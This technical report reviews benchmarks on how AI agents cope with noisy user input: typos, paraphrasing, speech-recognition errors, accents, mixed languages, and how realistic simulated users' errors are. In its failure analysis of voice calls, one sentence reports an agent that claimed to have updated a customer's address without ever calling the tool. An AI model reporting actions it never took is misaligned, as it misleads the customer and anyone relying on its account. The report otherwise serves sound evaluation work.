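The paper's summary reports a loss of less than 5% from noisy wording. That figure averages the first four rows, including two kinds of paraphrased description that do almost no harm, so it understates the effect of typos. Typos lower the score by 7.7 points, about 12% of the average clean score of 66.3%.

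The loss is uncertain for any one model. The published 95% intervals extend about 9 points either side of each estimate, and only five of the 21 exclude zero. They are probably too wide, because they are about the size expected if the clean and misspelled scores were treated as separate samples. Wang's rule of thumb for paired tests gives about 6.6 points either side for a typical model. All 21 models did worse with typos, which is unlikely to be chance. But they all received the same misspelled requests, so a few faulty requests could have lowered every score.

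GPT-5.4 checked 50 of the misspelled requests and found that one, the hospital appointment with the misspelled names, had become ambiguous. If the same share of all 199 requests is ambiguous, this could explain up to 2 of the 7.7 points. But with only one case in 50, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%.

The typos were also dense. The instructions asked for two to four typos, but one request, which begins "Fidn a Lndscape Architect who is experinced 5 yers", has five misspelled words out of 16. That is 31%, well above the 12% at which accuracy began to fall in Hu and colleagues' tests. A single typo in a customer's long message should cause less trouble.

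The same request shows how a typo can damage a tool argument without changing the request's meaning. GPT-5.4 gave it full marks for keeping the intent, but an agent that copied "Lndscape Architect" into a search for tradespeople would probably find nobody. The list of protected words evidently didn't include this job title.

Exact grading can penalise copied typos even when they are harmless. In one task, the agent has to add "Lunch with friends" to a calendar. If the request said "Lucnh with friends" and the agent copied it, an exact comparison would mark the call wrong, though the user could still read the entry. The benchmark's list of error types includes copied values like this, but the paper doesn't count how many of the typo failures they caused, or how often a model asked about a typo, which would also score 0.

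Larger models were no more robust to typos. Qwen3 lost 8.5 points with 8 billion parameters, 10.6 with 14 billion and 10.1 with 32 billion, while o4-mini lost 9.0. These differences are too small to rank the models, and none of these models is as strong as the best of late 2026. GPT-5.2 lost less than a point on general-knowledge questions when a tenth of the words had typos, so a current frontier agent may well lose less than 7.7 points on these tasks.

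### Comparing typos with other failures

The table suggests that misleading tool information does about five times as much harm as typos, but some of that difference comes from the answer key. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can choose between `country_info.capital` and an added tool called `cou_info.cap`. The model chose the first, which seems sensible, but the key accepts only the second. Without the two kinds of change that use abbreviated names like this, the average loss falls to about 31 points.

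The losses also apply only when the problem occurs. The benchmark puts typos in every misspelled request and makes the first tool call fail in every runtime test. A business also needs to know how often each problem happens. As a rough estimate:

overall loss = share of requests affected × loss when affected

If 30% of customers' requests contained typos as damaging as the benchmark's and 2% ran into a tool error, the overall loss would be 0.30 × 7.7 ≈ 2.3 points from typos and 0.02 × 29.3 ≈ 0.6 points from tool errors. Typos would then cause the larger overall loss, even though a tool error is more damaging when it occurs. These shares are invented, but a business can measure the real ones in its logs.

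### Why paraphrase costs 2 points in one test and 15 in another

In Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's test, rephrasing lowered the scores of five open models by an average of 14.6 points, about seven times the average paraphrase loss in *AgentRobustBench*. The relative losses were 13% to 19% for the open models, 17% for GPT-4o mini, 15% for o1-mini and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AgentRobustBench* says the 13% to 19% range covers both rephrasing and changes to the set of tools, but it covers only rephrasing. Adding similar tools without rephrasing the requests lowered scores by only 1% to 8%.

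The two tests changed different parts of the request. *AgentRobustBench* used a model to paraphrase requests, with instructions to leave locations, names, numbers, dates and other specific entities unchanged. But a substantial share of Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's rewrites changed how a name was written, as in the "Miami, FL" case, and their grader rejected the new form.

A rough calculation gives losses similar to those in *AgentRobustBench* once these mismatches are set aside. The mismatches explain 70% to 90% of errors overall. If they explain the same share of the extra failures caused by rephrasing, other errors account for about 1.5 to 4.4 of the 14.6 points lost. The average paraphrase loss in *AgentRobustBench* was 2.1 points. The tests used different models and mostly different tasks, so the match may be partly luck, but it supports the view that paraphrasing ordinary words does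 little harm.

Some mismatches are real errors, however. If a weather service recognises only "Miami", a call with "Miami, FL" would fail in use, and the strict grader is right to reject it. A tester should therefore run the call where possible, or make the grader accept exactly the forms that the real tool accepts.

### Wrong tools and longer conversations

Rephrasing can also lead an agent to choose the wrong tool. In another LlamaIndex bug report, an agent asked to "summarise the document" used a search tool instead of the intended one, and the developers fixed this by rewriting the tools' descriptions.

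*ToolRobustBench* makes such mistakes more likely by including tools with similar purposes. In one task, a user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". One tool plans routes and another estimates travel times, so the right choice depends on a small part of the sentence. Across all its altered requests, 89.9% of failures came from choosing the wrong tool. GPT-5.4 mini completed 21 of 30 tasks whether or not it was told to reason about the arguments.

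The benchmark alters requests in four ways. One changes only the wording, such as by paraphrasing or using indirect phrasing, while the others leave out details, add distractions or introduce contradictions. None imitates typos, and the results don't separate the four. At the mildest level, they lowered success by 1.0 to 6.8 points, averaging 3.0 across seven models. At the harshest level, success fell to about 49%, but many of those requests had changed in content.

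In longer conversations, an agent could recover by asking the user for clarification, but there is little evidence on how typos affect them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added five types of noise to the user's side of τ²-bench: ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, redundant instructions, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. They also optimised the prompt that generates the noise to lower a strong model's performance as much as possible. The resulting drops, such as GPT-5.2's fall from 81% to 72%, therefore don't measure the effect of misspelling or ordinary carelessness.

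No published test on τ-bench or its successors seems to change only the customer's spelling. A tester could build one fairly easily by adding a typo filter to the simulated user's messages. For each misspelled value the agent needs, the tester could record whether the agent copied it, corrected it, asked about it or used something else. The task's score alone would not distinguish an agent that asked about the misspelling "Rosi" from one that guessed "Rossi".

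### How serious the risk is

Spelling noise appears to be a minor risk in words that the agent only has to understand, such as "exchange" or "keyboard". The 7.7-point loss was measured with dense typos and mostly weaker models, in a test where the agent couldn't ask questions. Indirect requests look more dangerous, since they made a much stronger model leave out required actions in Chen and colleagues' tests.

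The risk is greater for values that the agent copies, but it depends on the type of value. A mistyped order number or surname usually makes a lookup fail, so a good agent should recover with an extra message. A wrong quantity, date or amount can go unnoticed because the tool accepts it and nothing else in the conversation contradicts it. The same is true of addresses and other text that the tool saves without checking. This ranking is an inference from how the tools work, because no benchmark here reports how much typos reduce performance for each type of argument.

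A tester with limited time should put some typos in quantities, dates and addresses, which most tests keep free of typos, and score these cases separately. The agent passes if it notices the problem or repeats the value clearly enough for the customer to correct it before the agent acts. The simulated customer must have the right value and object when the agent repeats a wrong one, or the confirmation step will catch nothing.

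## Speech recognition errors in voice agents

In voice agents, speech recognition errors take the place of typos. In a cascaded voice agent, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the caller's speech into text, a language model reads the text and calls tools, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. If the recogniser turns "14 Elm Street" into "40 Elm Street", the language model receives a wrong address that is spelled correctly, so the error is harder to notice than a typo such as "Steet". An audio-native model processes the sound directly. It can also mishear the address, but there is no transcript to show how it interpreted the speech.

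### Three ways to test

A tester can edit a written request to look like a transcript, have a synthetic voice read it to a speech recogniser, or let a simulated caller hold a live conversation with the agent.

| Method | What the tester controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text | Exactly which words change | The mistakes a real recogniser makes, and any chance to ask the caller |
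| Synthesise speech and transcribe it | The words, the voice and the background noise | The way real callers speak, and any chance to ask them |
| Hold a live audio conversation | The caller's task, the voice and the noise | A clear cause for each failure, and usually real callers' voices |

Hu and colleagues edited text for the speech tests in HIVE. They had also built the second method, which transcribes synthetic speech, but didn't use it because they expected the recogniser to make almost no errors. In *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), three speech synthesisers read out requests for tool calls. Whisper, a widely used recogniser, got 3% to 5% of the words wrong in the clean recordings and 4% to 8% with background noise. These results suggest that synthetic speech produces more real recognition errors than Hu and colleagues expected, though probably fewer than a customer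 in a noisy street would cause.

Only a live conversation tests timing. A caller may say "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and an agent that acts too early will place the order with the first number. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more controlled way to run live tests. The tester takes a recorded request, such as one to send a package to 15 Oak Street, and makes a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen". The same agent handles both versions. With the damaged copy, it has to ask for the number. It fails if it guesses, even correctly, or if it places a wrong order and later cancels it.

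### One wrong word

The usual measure of a recogniser's quality is word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words the caller said

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, show why this can mislead. In their example, a caller says five words, "Set the temperature to 22". The first two transcripts below are from the paper, and the third is invented.

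| Transcript | Errors | WER | Resulting temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a temperature to 22 | 1 substitution | 1/5 = 20% | 22 |
| Set the temperature to 32 | 1 substitution | 1/5 = 20% | 32 |
| Um set the the temperature to 22 please | 3 insertions | 3/5 = 60% | 22 |

The first two transcripts have the same WER, but only one gives the wrong temperature. The third has three times as many errors, but they are harmless.

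Their test, SpeechEvalX, uses 594 spoken requests from two benchmarks. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to make the right tool call for 540 of them and no call for the other 54. It read either a perfect transcript or the output of one of three recognisers:

| Transcript | WER | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
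| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

WER ranked these three recognisers correctly, so it is somewhat useful for comparing products. It is much worse at identifying which transcripts will cause trouble. It also counted some harmless differences as errors because the researchers didn't convert numbers to a common form, so "twenty-two" didn't match "22".

To measure the effect of individual words, they took 210 requests and changed one word at a time, using the same kind of edit each time. The table shows the resulting losses next to the results when the three recognisers made errors of the same type. A transcript with several errors can appear in more than one row.

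| Word affected | Points lost from one edit | Recogniser transcripts with such an error | Share with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 42 | 48% |
| Number | 21.9 | 104 | 34% |
| Name | 17.1 | 128 | 29% |
| Word that signals the intent | 12.4 | 87 | 26% |
| Other detail the tool needs | 9.5 | 159 | 18% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 201 | 9% |
| Any other word | 1.4 | 236 | 7% |

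A negation error does the most damage, but recognisers rarely made one. Errors in names and numbers preceded more wrong results in total (37 and 35, against 20 for negations), so a tester should probably check names and numbers first.

The loss for numbers is surprisingly small, with only 51 of the 210 requests going from right to wrong. If every edit had replaced one value with another, as 32 replaced 22, nearly all the correct calls would have become wrong and the loss would have been around 80 points. Perhaps some edits changed only how the number was written, or the right value appeared elsewhere in the request. A number with the wrong value is therefore likely to do much more harm than the table suggests.

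The 210 requests are also unusual because each had to contain a suitable word of every type. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results, losing 23.3 points for negations and 19.0 for numbers. Neither model could ask the caller to repeat anything.

### Fillers, run-on sentences and homophones

Callers also phrase things differently from people who type. For HIVE, a language model rephrased written questions as someone might say them aloud, and later steps cleaned up the result. The table shows the average relative loss for five small models on six benchmarks.

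| Version of the question | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| *Spoken style* | |
| Prepared talk | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 7.4% |
| Casual conversation, fillers deleted | 7.6% |
| Casual conversation, wording tidied but order kept | 7.0% |
| Casual conversation, compressed | 24.1% |
| *Written style* | |
| Fillers added | 4.4% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | 2.7% |
| Homophones substituted | 0.4% |

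Adding "um" and "like" to a written question lowers accuracy, but deleting them from a conversational one doesn't raise accuracy, so the fillers can't be the only problem. The conversational versions also run sentences together, averaging 18 commas and less than one full stop per question.

Hu and colleagues give an example of how this misleads a model. One problem asks how many plays are left in two DVDs that each last for 1,000 plays, after one has had 356 and the other 135. From the written version, Llama-3.1-8B correctly calculated

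(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

In the conversational version, the fact about 1,000 plays came in the middle of a long chain of clauses. The model applied it to the pair of DVDs and calculated

1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

The arithmetic is right both times. In 11 of the 20 failures the researchers read, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In five others, it answered the wrong final question. None of the 20 was an arithmetic error. A voice agent could similarly confuse the details when a caller describes a keyboard and a thermostat together.

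The loss appeared mainly when a model had to work out an answer. In arithmetic and programming, models scored 6 to 7 points lower on spoken versions than on versions with typing errors, but on multiple-choice questions there was no difference. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, its loss on casual speech fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and its loss on compressed speech grew from 27.0 to 33.5. These reasoning results come from one model and 164 problems.

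The compressed version imitates dictation software that uses a language model to shorten what the user said. It averaged 26 words, compared with 41 in the original written question, and part of its 24.1% loss probably came from rewrites that changed the question. The test used Qwen2.5-7B with instructions to be concise, not a commercial dictation product, and a stronger model might drop fewer details.

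HIVE's homophones caused only a tiny loss, while changing a single word in SpeechEvalX could lower scores by more than 20 points. The two tests changed different words. HIVE swapped at most three words per question and never changed number words. A typical edit turned "a week" into "a weak", which is easy to correct from context. SpeechEvalX deliberately changed numbers, names and negations, and a request for 32 degrees makes as much sense as one for 22. HIVE's result is better compared with SpeechEvalX's edits to unimportant words, which lowered scores by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. Testing with HIVE's homophones alone would wrongly suggest that recognition errors don't matter.

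### Speech and tool calls in stronger models

The performance of some larger models drops less when a request is spoken. Laskar and colleagues tested 313 requests from Confetti, a benchmark of customer conversations that require tool calls. Each model received the requests as text, as audio, or as a transcript of the audio from a separate speech recogniser.

| Model | Text | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
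| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2% | 60.4% | 58.9% |

Listening directly was no better overall than reading a transcript. The losses, between 1.7 and 5.2 points, are smaller than in SpeechEvalX. Stronger models may explain some of the difference, and so may the scoring, which gives credit for text values close in meaning to the correct one.

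The audio scores are averages over six synthetic voices, and the choice of voice affected them more than the switch from text to speech. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 64.0% with one voice, the same as on text, and 54.0% with another, so testing with only one voice could have shown no loss or a 10-point loss.

The researchers also looked at cases in which a model made the right call from text but not from audio. The most common failure, in 40% to 57% of these cases depending on the model, was choosing the right tool but filling in a wrong value. In another 26% to 37%, the model made the wrong decision about whether to act. Some of these failures may come from random variation between runs rather than from the audio. Gemini was right from text but wrong from audio in 229 of 1,878 pairs (12%), yet its average score was only 2.6 points lower with audio, so it must also have succeeded from audio in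 many cases where it failed from text.

### Names, emails and medicines

In a phone call, the words the agent needs first are often the hardest to recognise. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested 12 voice agents in live conversations with a simulated caller, using 213 tasks from airlines, healthcare staffing and IT support. For the seven cascaded agents, it also measured how often the recogniser got important details right, such as names, dates and confirmation codes. Accuracy on these details correlated very strongly with the share of tasks completed (r = 0.93). Agents whose recognisers got less than 70% of the details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others.

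Word error rate would largely miss this problem, because it hardly rises when a confirmation code has one wrong character. The correlation doesn't prove that recognition caused the whole difference, since a company that picks a good recogniser may also pick a good language model. Two of the agents used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

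*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) isolates the problem better with a simpler task. The agent only had to phone a simulated customer, ask for a missing detail and save it exactly. The customer was cooperative and spelled accurately on request. A text agent completed all 200 tasks. The researchers then ran each task by voice three times, once on a normal line, once on a noisy line, and once with a customer who interrupted and restarted sentences. Four voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI succeeded all three times on only 14% to 41% of tasks.

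| Detail | Correct in all three calls |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Property names | 18% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Invented names | 3% |
| Medicines | 2% |

Dates and times have few possible forms, so an agent can often work out one it only partly heard. These agents had no list of medicines to choose from, so a medicine's name could be almost any string of syllables to them.

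Requiring three correct calls in a row is a strict standard. If the calls succeeded independently and equally often, a 2% result for medicines would mean that about one call in four succeeded, and 8% for email addresses would mean about two in five. The medicine figure is based on a single success in 60 attempts.

The agents' own checks fixed few errors. OpenAI's stronger setting first recorded the wrong value for 69% of details, Google's agent for 65% and xAI's for 42%. When the agents checked a wrong value by reading it back or asking for the spelling, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Strict instructions for spelling and reading back helped, but an agent that asks about a detail may still fail to correct the error.

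Errors also add up over a call. When an agent had to collect three details, it got each one right 75% of the time and all three right in 53% of calls. If the errors had been independent, it would have got all three right in only 42% of calls (0.75³). The gap is probably due to difficult voices and bad lines, which can spoil several details in the same call.

### Whole calls in τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of the text benchmark's customer-service tasks into phone calls. It keeps the same tasks, tools and databases, so its scores are directly comparable with those of text agents. The clean version has American voices, no background noise and no interruptions. The realistic version adds varied accents, noise, lost fragments of sound, coughs and callers who interrupt.

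| Audio-native agent | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. Some of that gap is due to reasoning rather than mishearing, because GPT-5 reasons before it acts and these voice agents had little time to do so. GPT-4.1, a text model without this reasoning step, completed 54%, only 3 points more than the best voice agent with clean audio.

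Two annotators looked for the first serious mistake in each of 91 failed calls, all on tasks that text agents or voice agents with clean audio could complete. They attributed 26 failures to transcription, 29 to faulty reasoning by the agent and 14 to the simulated caller. Transcription errors often came during the identity check, where agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't do anything else. Other failures were unrelated to transcription. In one call, the agent said that it had updated an address but never called the tool.

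Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. xAI's reasoning model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, scored 29 points higher than the company's earlier agent did with realistic audio. This large gain supports the view that much of the original gap came from reasoning rather than speech recognition.

Another tester, Artificial Analysis, measured a lower score of 52.1% for the same model on the 278 tasks in May, according to BestHub's *First End-to-End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. The two runs of this benchmark differ by 15 points, so scores from different testers shouldn't go on the same chart. In August, Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* gave 56.5% for that newer model, 45.7% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 37.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. These figures are probably comparable with the 52.1%, in which case the leading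 score had risen by about 4 points since May.

The leading voice model has changed since August, but on a different measure. In September, Gemini 3.8 Live scored 82.6 on Artificial Analysis's Speech to Speech Index, just ahead of GPT-Live-1 Astra at 81.5 (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). In October, Riley (2026) reported another new leader in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*. The index score is not the percentage of τ-Voice tasks that an agent completes.

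### Accents

Ray and colleagues added one kind of difficulty at a time to the 114 retail tasks to find out which part of the realistic audio lowered scores. The table shows the change in points for each.

| Added to clean audio | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Accents | −1 | −11 | −18 |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking | −11 | −14 | +4 |
| All three | −15 | −26 | −10 |

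Accents reduced success rates the most on average, but the effect varied by company. The success rate of Google's agent barely fell, while that of xAI's agent fell by more than a third. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired tests, the standard error is about 5 points, so the drop for xAI is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the drop for OpenAI probably isn't either. The exact sizes of the drops are doubtful, though. xAI's agent did better with all three difficulties (39%) than with accents alone (30%), which is hard to explain if accents really lower its success rate by 18 points.

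The accents were also synthetic. A speech synthesiser produced them from descriptions of imaginary callers, without recordings of people from the communities concerned. Bogavelli and colleagues also point out that τ-Voice changes the caller's personality along with the accent, so an agent might do worse because the caller is curt or long-winded rather than because of the accent.

EVA-Bench varies the accent separately. With a French accent, the cascaded agents' task completion rate fell by 10 points on average, and the worst agent's fell by 17. None of the three audio-native agents that speak directly showed a significant loss of accuracy. When café noise was added to the accent, the cascaded agents lost 19 points and the audio-native ones no more than 5 on average. This suggests that a separate recogniser is a weak point for accented speech. However, the cascaded agents varied widely, and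 xAI's result in τ-Voice shows that an audio-native model can be vulnerable too.

Small tests can exaggerate differences between voices. In τ-Elicitation, the gap between the best and worst of five synthetic voices was 27 points for OpenAI's agent, 28 for Google's and 15 for xAI's. If each voice made 40 of the 200 calls and about half succeeded, each voice's success rate would have a standard error of 8 points, and the best and worst of five equally easy voices would typically differ by about 18 points by chance. Only Google's agent showed significant differences among the voices. To find out whether an agent serves some callers worse, a tester needs recordings of real speakers and far more calls per accent. Barres, one of τ-Voice's developers, lists a 2026 benchmark, μ-Bench, with 4,270 utterances from real customer calls in five locales, but it tests transcription, not whether an agent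 completes the caller's task.

### Mixed languages in speech

A caller who switches languages gives the agent an extra problem, because it has to recognise which language each word belongs to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CS3-Bench*, asked seven speech models 362 factual questions in Mandarin that contained English names or terms. Accuracy was far lower than on English versions of the same questions:

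| Model | English | Mandarin with English words |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| VITA-Audio | 49.4% | 37.0% |
| VocalNet-ML | 77.1% | 26.2% |

VocalNet-ML lost 66% of its score. As with written messages, the choice of clean baseline affects the result. Without a purely Mandarin version of the questions, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from mixing languages and how much from weaker Mandarin. That version would have been awkward to make because the researchers kept only questions that are hard to phrase without English.

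The researchers blame the losses mainly on models mishearing the English words. As a partial test, they took a version of VocalNet-ML already trained on mixed-language speech and trained it to write down those words before answering. Its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.4%, only five more correct answers. The recordings were also easier than real calls, since the researchers used a synthetic voice and corrected recordings in which faulty speech had caused a recogniser to make mistakes. None of the questions required a tool call, so the results don't show how often an agent would save the wrong name or order the wrong product when a caller mixes languages.

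## Whether synthetic errors look like real users' errors

Nearly all the typos in these tests came from a program or a language model. How well the results apply to real customers depends on how often customers make errors, which errors they make, and whether certain people make most of them.

### How often people make errors

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (May 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It used 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. In each, a real user had sent at least four messages about one task, such as planning a trip. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks, and a rule-based grammar checker counted possible errors in the real and simulated users' messages. The simulated users were GPT and Gemma models playing either "a human user" (generic) or a persona that suited the task (specific), and UserLM, a model trained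 on real users' messages.

| User | Words per conversation | Errors | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.17 | 6.1 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, specific | 524 | 2.95 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.00 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, specific | 412 | 1.98 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.91 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, specific | 2,102 | 6.52 | 0.3 |

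The published table labels the error figures a "rate" but gives no unit. They are almost certainly average errors per conversation, because the study compares conversations by error count and reports a gap of 7.11 for GPT-4o mini, which is exactly 9.17 − 2.06. The last column here is the average number of errors divided by the average number of words.

GPT-5.2 with the generic persona made only about a quarter as many errors per word as real people. Its error count per conversation was similar on average, 9.91 against 9.17, because it wrote more than four times as many words. Its errors were also distributed differently across conversations. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of conversations, which is the average amount by which the error counts in one set would have to change to match the other, was 4.02. If GPT-5.2 had simply made slightly more errors in every conversation,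 the distance would have been 0.74, the difference between the averages.

GPT-4o mini and Gemma made few errors. Their prompts mentioned that people make typos but also told the models not to overdo it. UserLM's error counts were the closest to real ones, with a distance of 1.87, but it had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, one of the two sources of the real conversations.

The checker counts grammar and punctuation errors as well as typos, so its count is not a typo rate. Checkers of this kind can also flag an unusual product name or miss a typo that forms another word.

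Typing studies measure slips more directly. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) brings together data from people who copied sentences on touchscreens. In a laboratory, 30 Finnish speakers who were required to leave no errors still left 0.56% of their keystrokes wrong. In an online study, the figure was 3.44% across 5,140 typing samples from people using Google's keyboard without autocorrect.

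These are error rates per keystroke, while most tests set a rate per word. If errors were independent, about 3% of five-letter words typed in the laboratory and 16% of those typed online would contain an error. The true shares are probably lower, because several errors often fall in the same word.

Edited text has far fewer errors. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* cites a 1983 collection of over 50,000 misspellings from about 25 million words in scholarly databases, or roughly one word in 500.

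Suh and colleagues' careless typist, who misspells one word in five, makes slightly more errors than the online volunteers. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* usually tests error rates of 10%, 40% and 70% of words. The lowest falls between the laboratory and online figures, and the other two are far above both. But copying sentences for a study is different from writing to a shop about an order, so a sample of the assistant's own logs is the best guide to the right error rate.

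### Which errors they make

Two users with the same error rate can cause very different amounts of trouble for an agent. "i want to exchange my keyboard, its too loud" has three errors: a lower-case "i", a missing apostrophe and no full stop. "I want to exchnage my keybord. It's too luod." also has three, but they are misspellings of words the agent needs.

Many real errors are of the milder kind. *VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025) studied chats from 2018 and 2019 in which people reported incidents such as thefts and noise to safety teams, mostly at universities. A classifier that could detect 36 kinds of error labelled over 88% of the messages written by ordinary language models of the time as error-free, compared with fewer than 6% of the real messages. The most common error in real messages was punctuation, usually a missing full stop at the end. The ordinary models always included that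 full stop.

The classifier's categories also include sentence fragments and informal style, which are normal in a chat, so the result doesn't mean that 94% of people misspell words. In Hu and colleagues' tests, removing all capitals and punctuation lowered accuracy by only 2.7% in relative terms. A simulated user who always uses full stops is unrealistic, but that alone probably has little effect on the results.

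Li and colleagues then trained a simulator against a second model that classified messages as real or simulated. This made the simulator produce more errors, but over 55% of its messages still had none.

Many real users don't write sentences. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares synthetic queries with 1,000 real Danish ones sent to a search-based assistant. Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 40.4% were strings of keywords. Queries in one synthetic set averaged 6.5 words, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 0.2% of them were a single word, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. A typo in a one-word query is harder to recover from, because there are no other words to suggest what the user meant.

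Typing errors vary too. The table shows the percentage of keystrokes affected by each kind of error in the data that Shi and colleagues compiled. The first three groups could not correct their errors.

| Typists | Wrong key | Extra letter | Missing letter | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 young adults | 3.47 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease | 12.38 | 6.63 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
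| 15 people aged 67 to 89 | 5.80 | 4.60 | 10.80 | 0.00 |
| Online, no autocorrect (5,140 samples) | 1.78 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Online, autocorrect (148 samples) | 1.58 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

Swapped letters make up about 2% of the errors in the online samples. MulTypo chooses a swap 28% of the time, though it may make fewer because it can swap only certain letters. Swaps were more common in the scholarly databases, at 12.5% of misspellings, perhaps because people typed those texts with both hands on a full-sized keyboard. The right mix of errors therefore depends on the device. The mix also affects the measured loss, since a wrong key did nearly twice as much harm as a swap in Hu and colleagues' tests.

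Two other common assumptions, that typists get a word's first letter right and that their errors come from hitting a neighbouring key, also look doubtful. MulTypo never changes a word's first letter, but Kukich found a wrong first letter in 18% of the misspellings in typed telephone conversations on a network for deaf people. Only 27% of the misspellings involved a neighbouring key, so a generator that makes only such errors would miss most of them.

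Generators also produce few errors that are real words, but such errors made up 40% of those in a set of 924 essays. Autocorrect can add more, and *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) describes these added errors as very hard to detect. A phone might change Yusuf's "clicky switches" to "sticky switches". Every word is then spelled correctly, as with a speech recognition error, and the agent may treat his message as a complaint about a fault.

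### Borrowing real errors

Testers can avoid some of these assumptions by using errors that people have made. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) contains more than 350,000 corrections in over 15 languages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. MTNT contains about 75,000 noisy comments in English, French and Japanese from the discussion site Reddit.

In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish natural misspellings, which stay in the text where someone made them, from hybrid ones, which a program copies from a list into clean text. By this definition, Belinkov and Bisk's "natural" errors were hybrid, because the misspellings were real but a program determined where each one went and how many others surrounded it.

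Such collections show which errors people make, but not how often. Real misspellings are fairly rare, so researchers search large amounts of text and keep only the parts that contain them. Collections of corrections also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Programmers editing documentation may make different errors from customers typing on their phones.

Even real edits to a text may be poor evidence of how users' errors affect a model. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced the passages in reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Older language models such as BERT lost at most 3.06% of their score. But the edits included added details, updated facts and vandalism, and the questions stayed the same. The small loss therefore doesn't show that users' typos are harmless.

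A generator can also be based on real errors. *KeySense* (2026), a system for typing with ten fingers on a touchscreen, had too few real errors to learn from, so it fitted a simple model of finger slips to them and used that model to generate 146,331 misspellings of 7,700 words.

Checking that a generator produces the right mix of errors is harder. *DPCSpell* (2022), which presents a spelling corrector for Bangla, compared its artificial errors with public Facebook comments and found similar proportions of most types. But it searched the comments for misspellings already in its artificial set, so the check could not reveal any kind of error missing from that set.

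Human ratings have a different weakness, because they may not test whether the number of typos is realistic. English speakers judged about 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, although five of the 15 had typos in 70% of their words. The raters were asked only whether the typos looked human.

Real and synthetic errors can also differ in how much they reduce a model's performance. In the arithmetic test described earlier, MulTypo's errors reduced performance less than real misspellings from Wikipedia did, while errors from the generator that ignores keyboard layout reduced it more. No published study seems to make this comparison with a current frontier model.

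### When people try to spot the simulated user

Chen and colleagues, who built the customer simulator TRACER, tested realism by asking trained judges to pick the real customer from pairs of conversations. The judges were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the simulated customer. They could also select reasons why a customer seemed artificial:

| Simulated customer | Judges chose correctly | Lacked human imperfections | Gave too much information at once | Too cooperative |
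|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and role-playing models | Over 98% (general models) | 94–99% | 78–87% | 81–86% |
| Trained on real conversations | 61.8% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 30.4% |
| TRACER | 49.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 27.2% |

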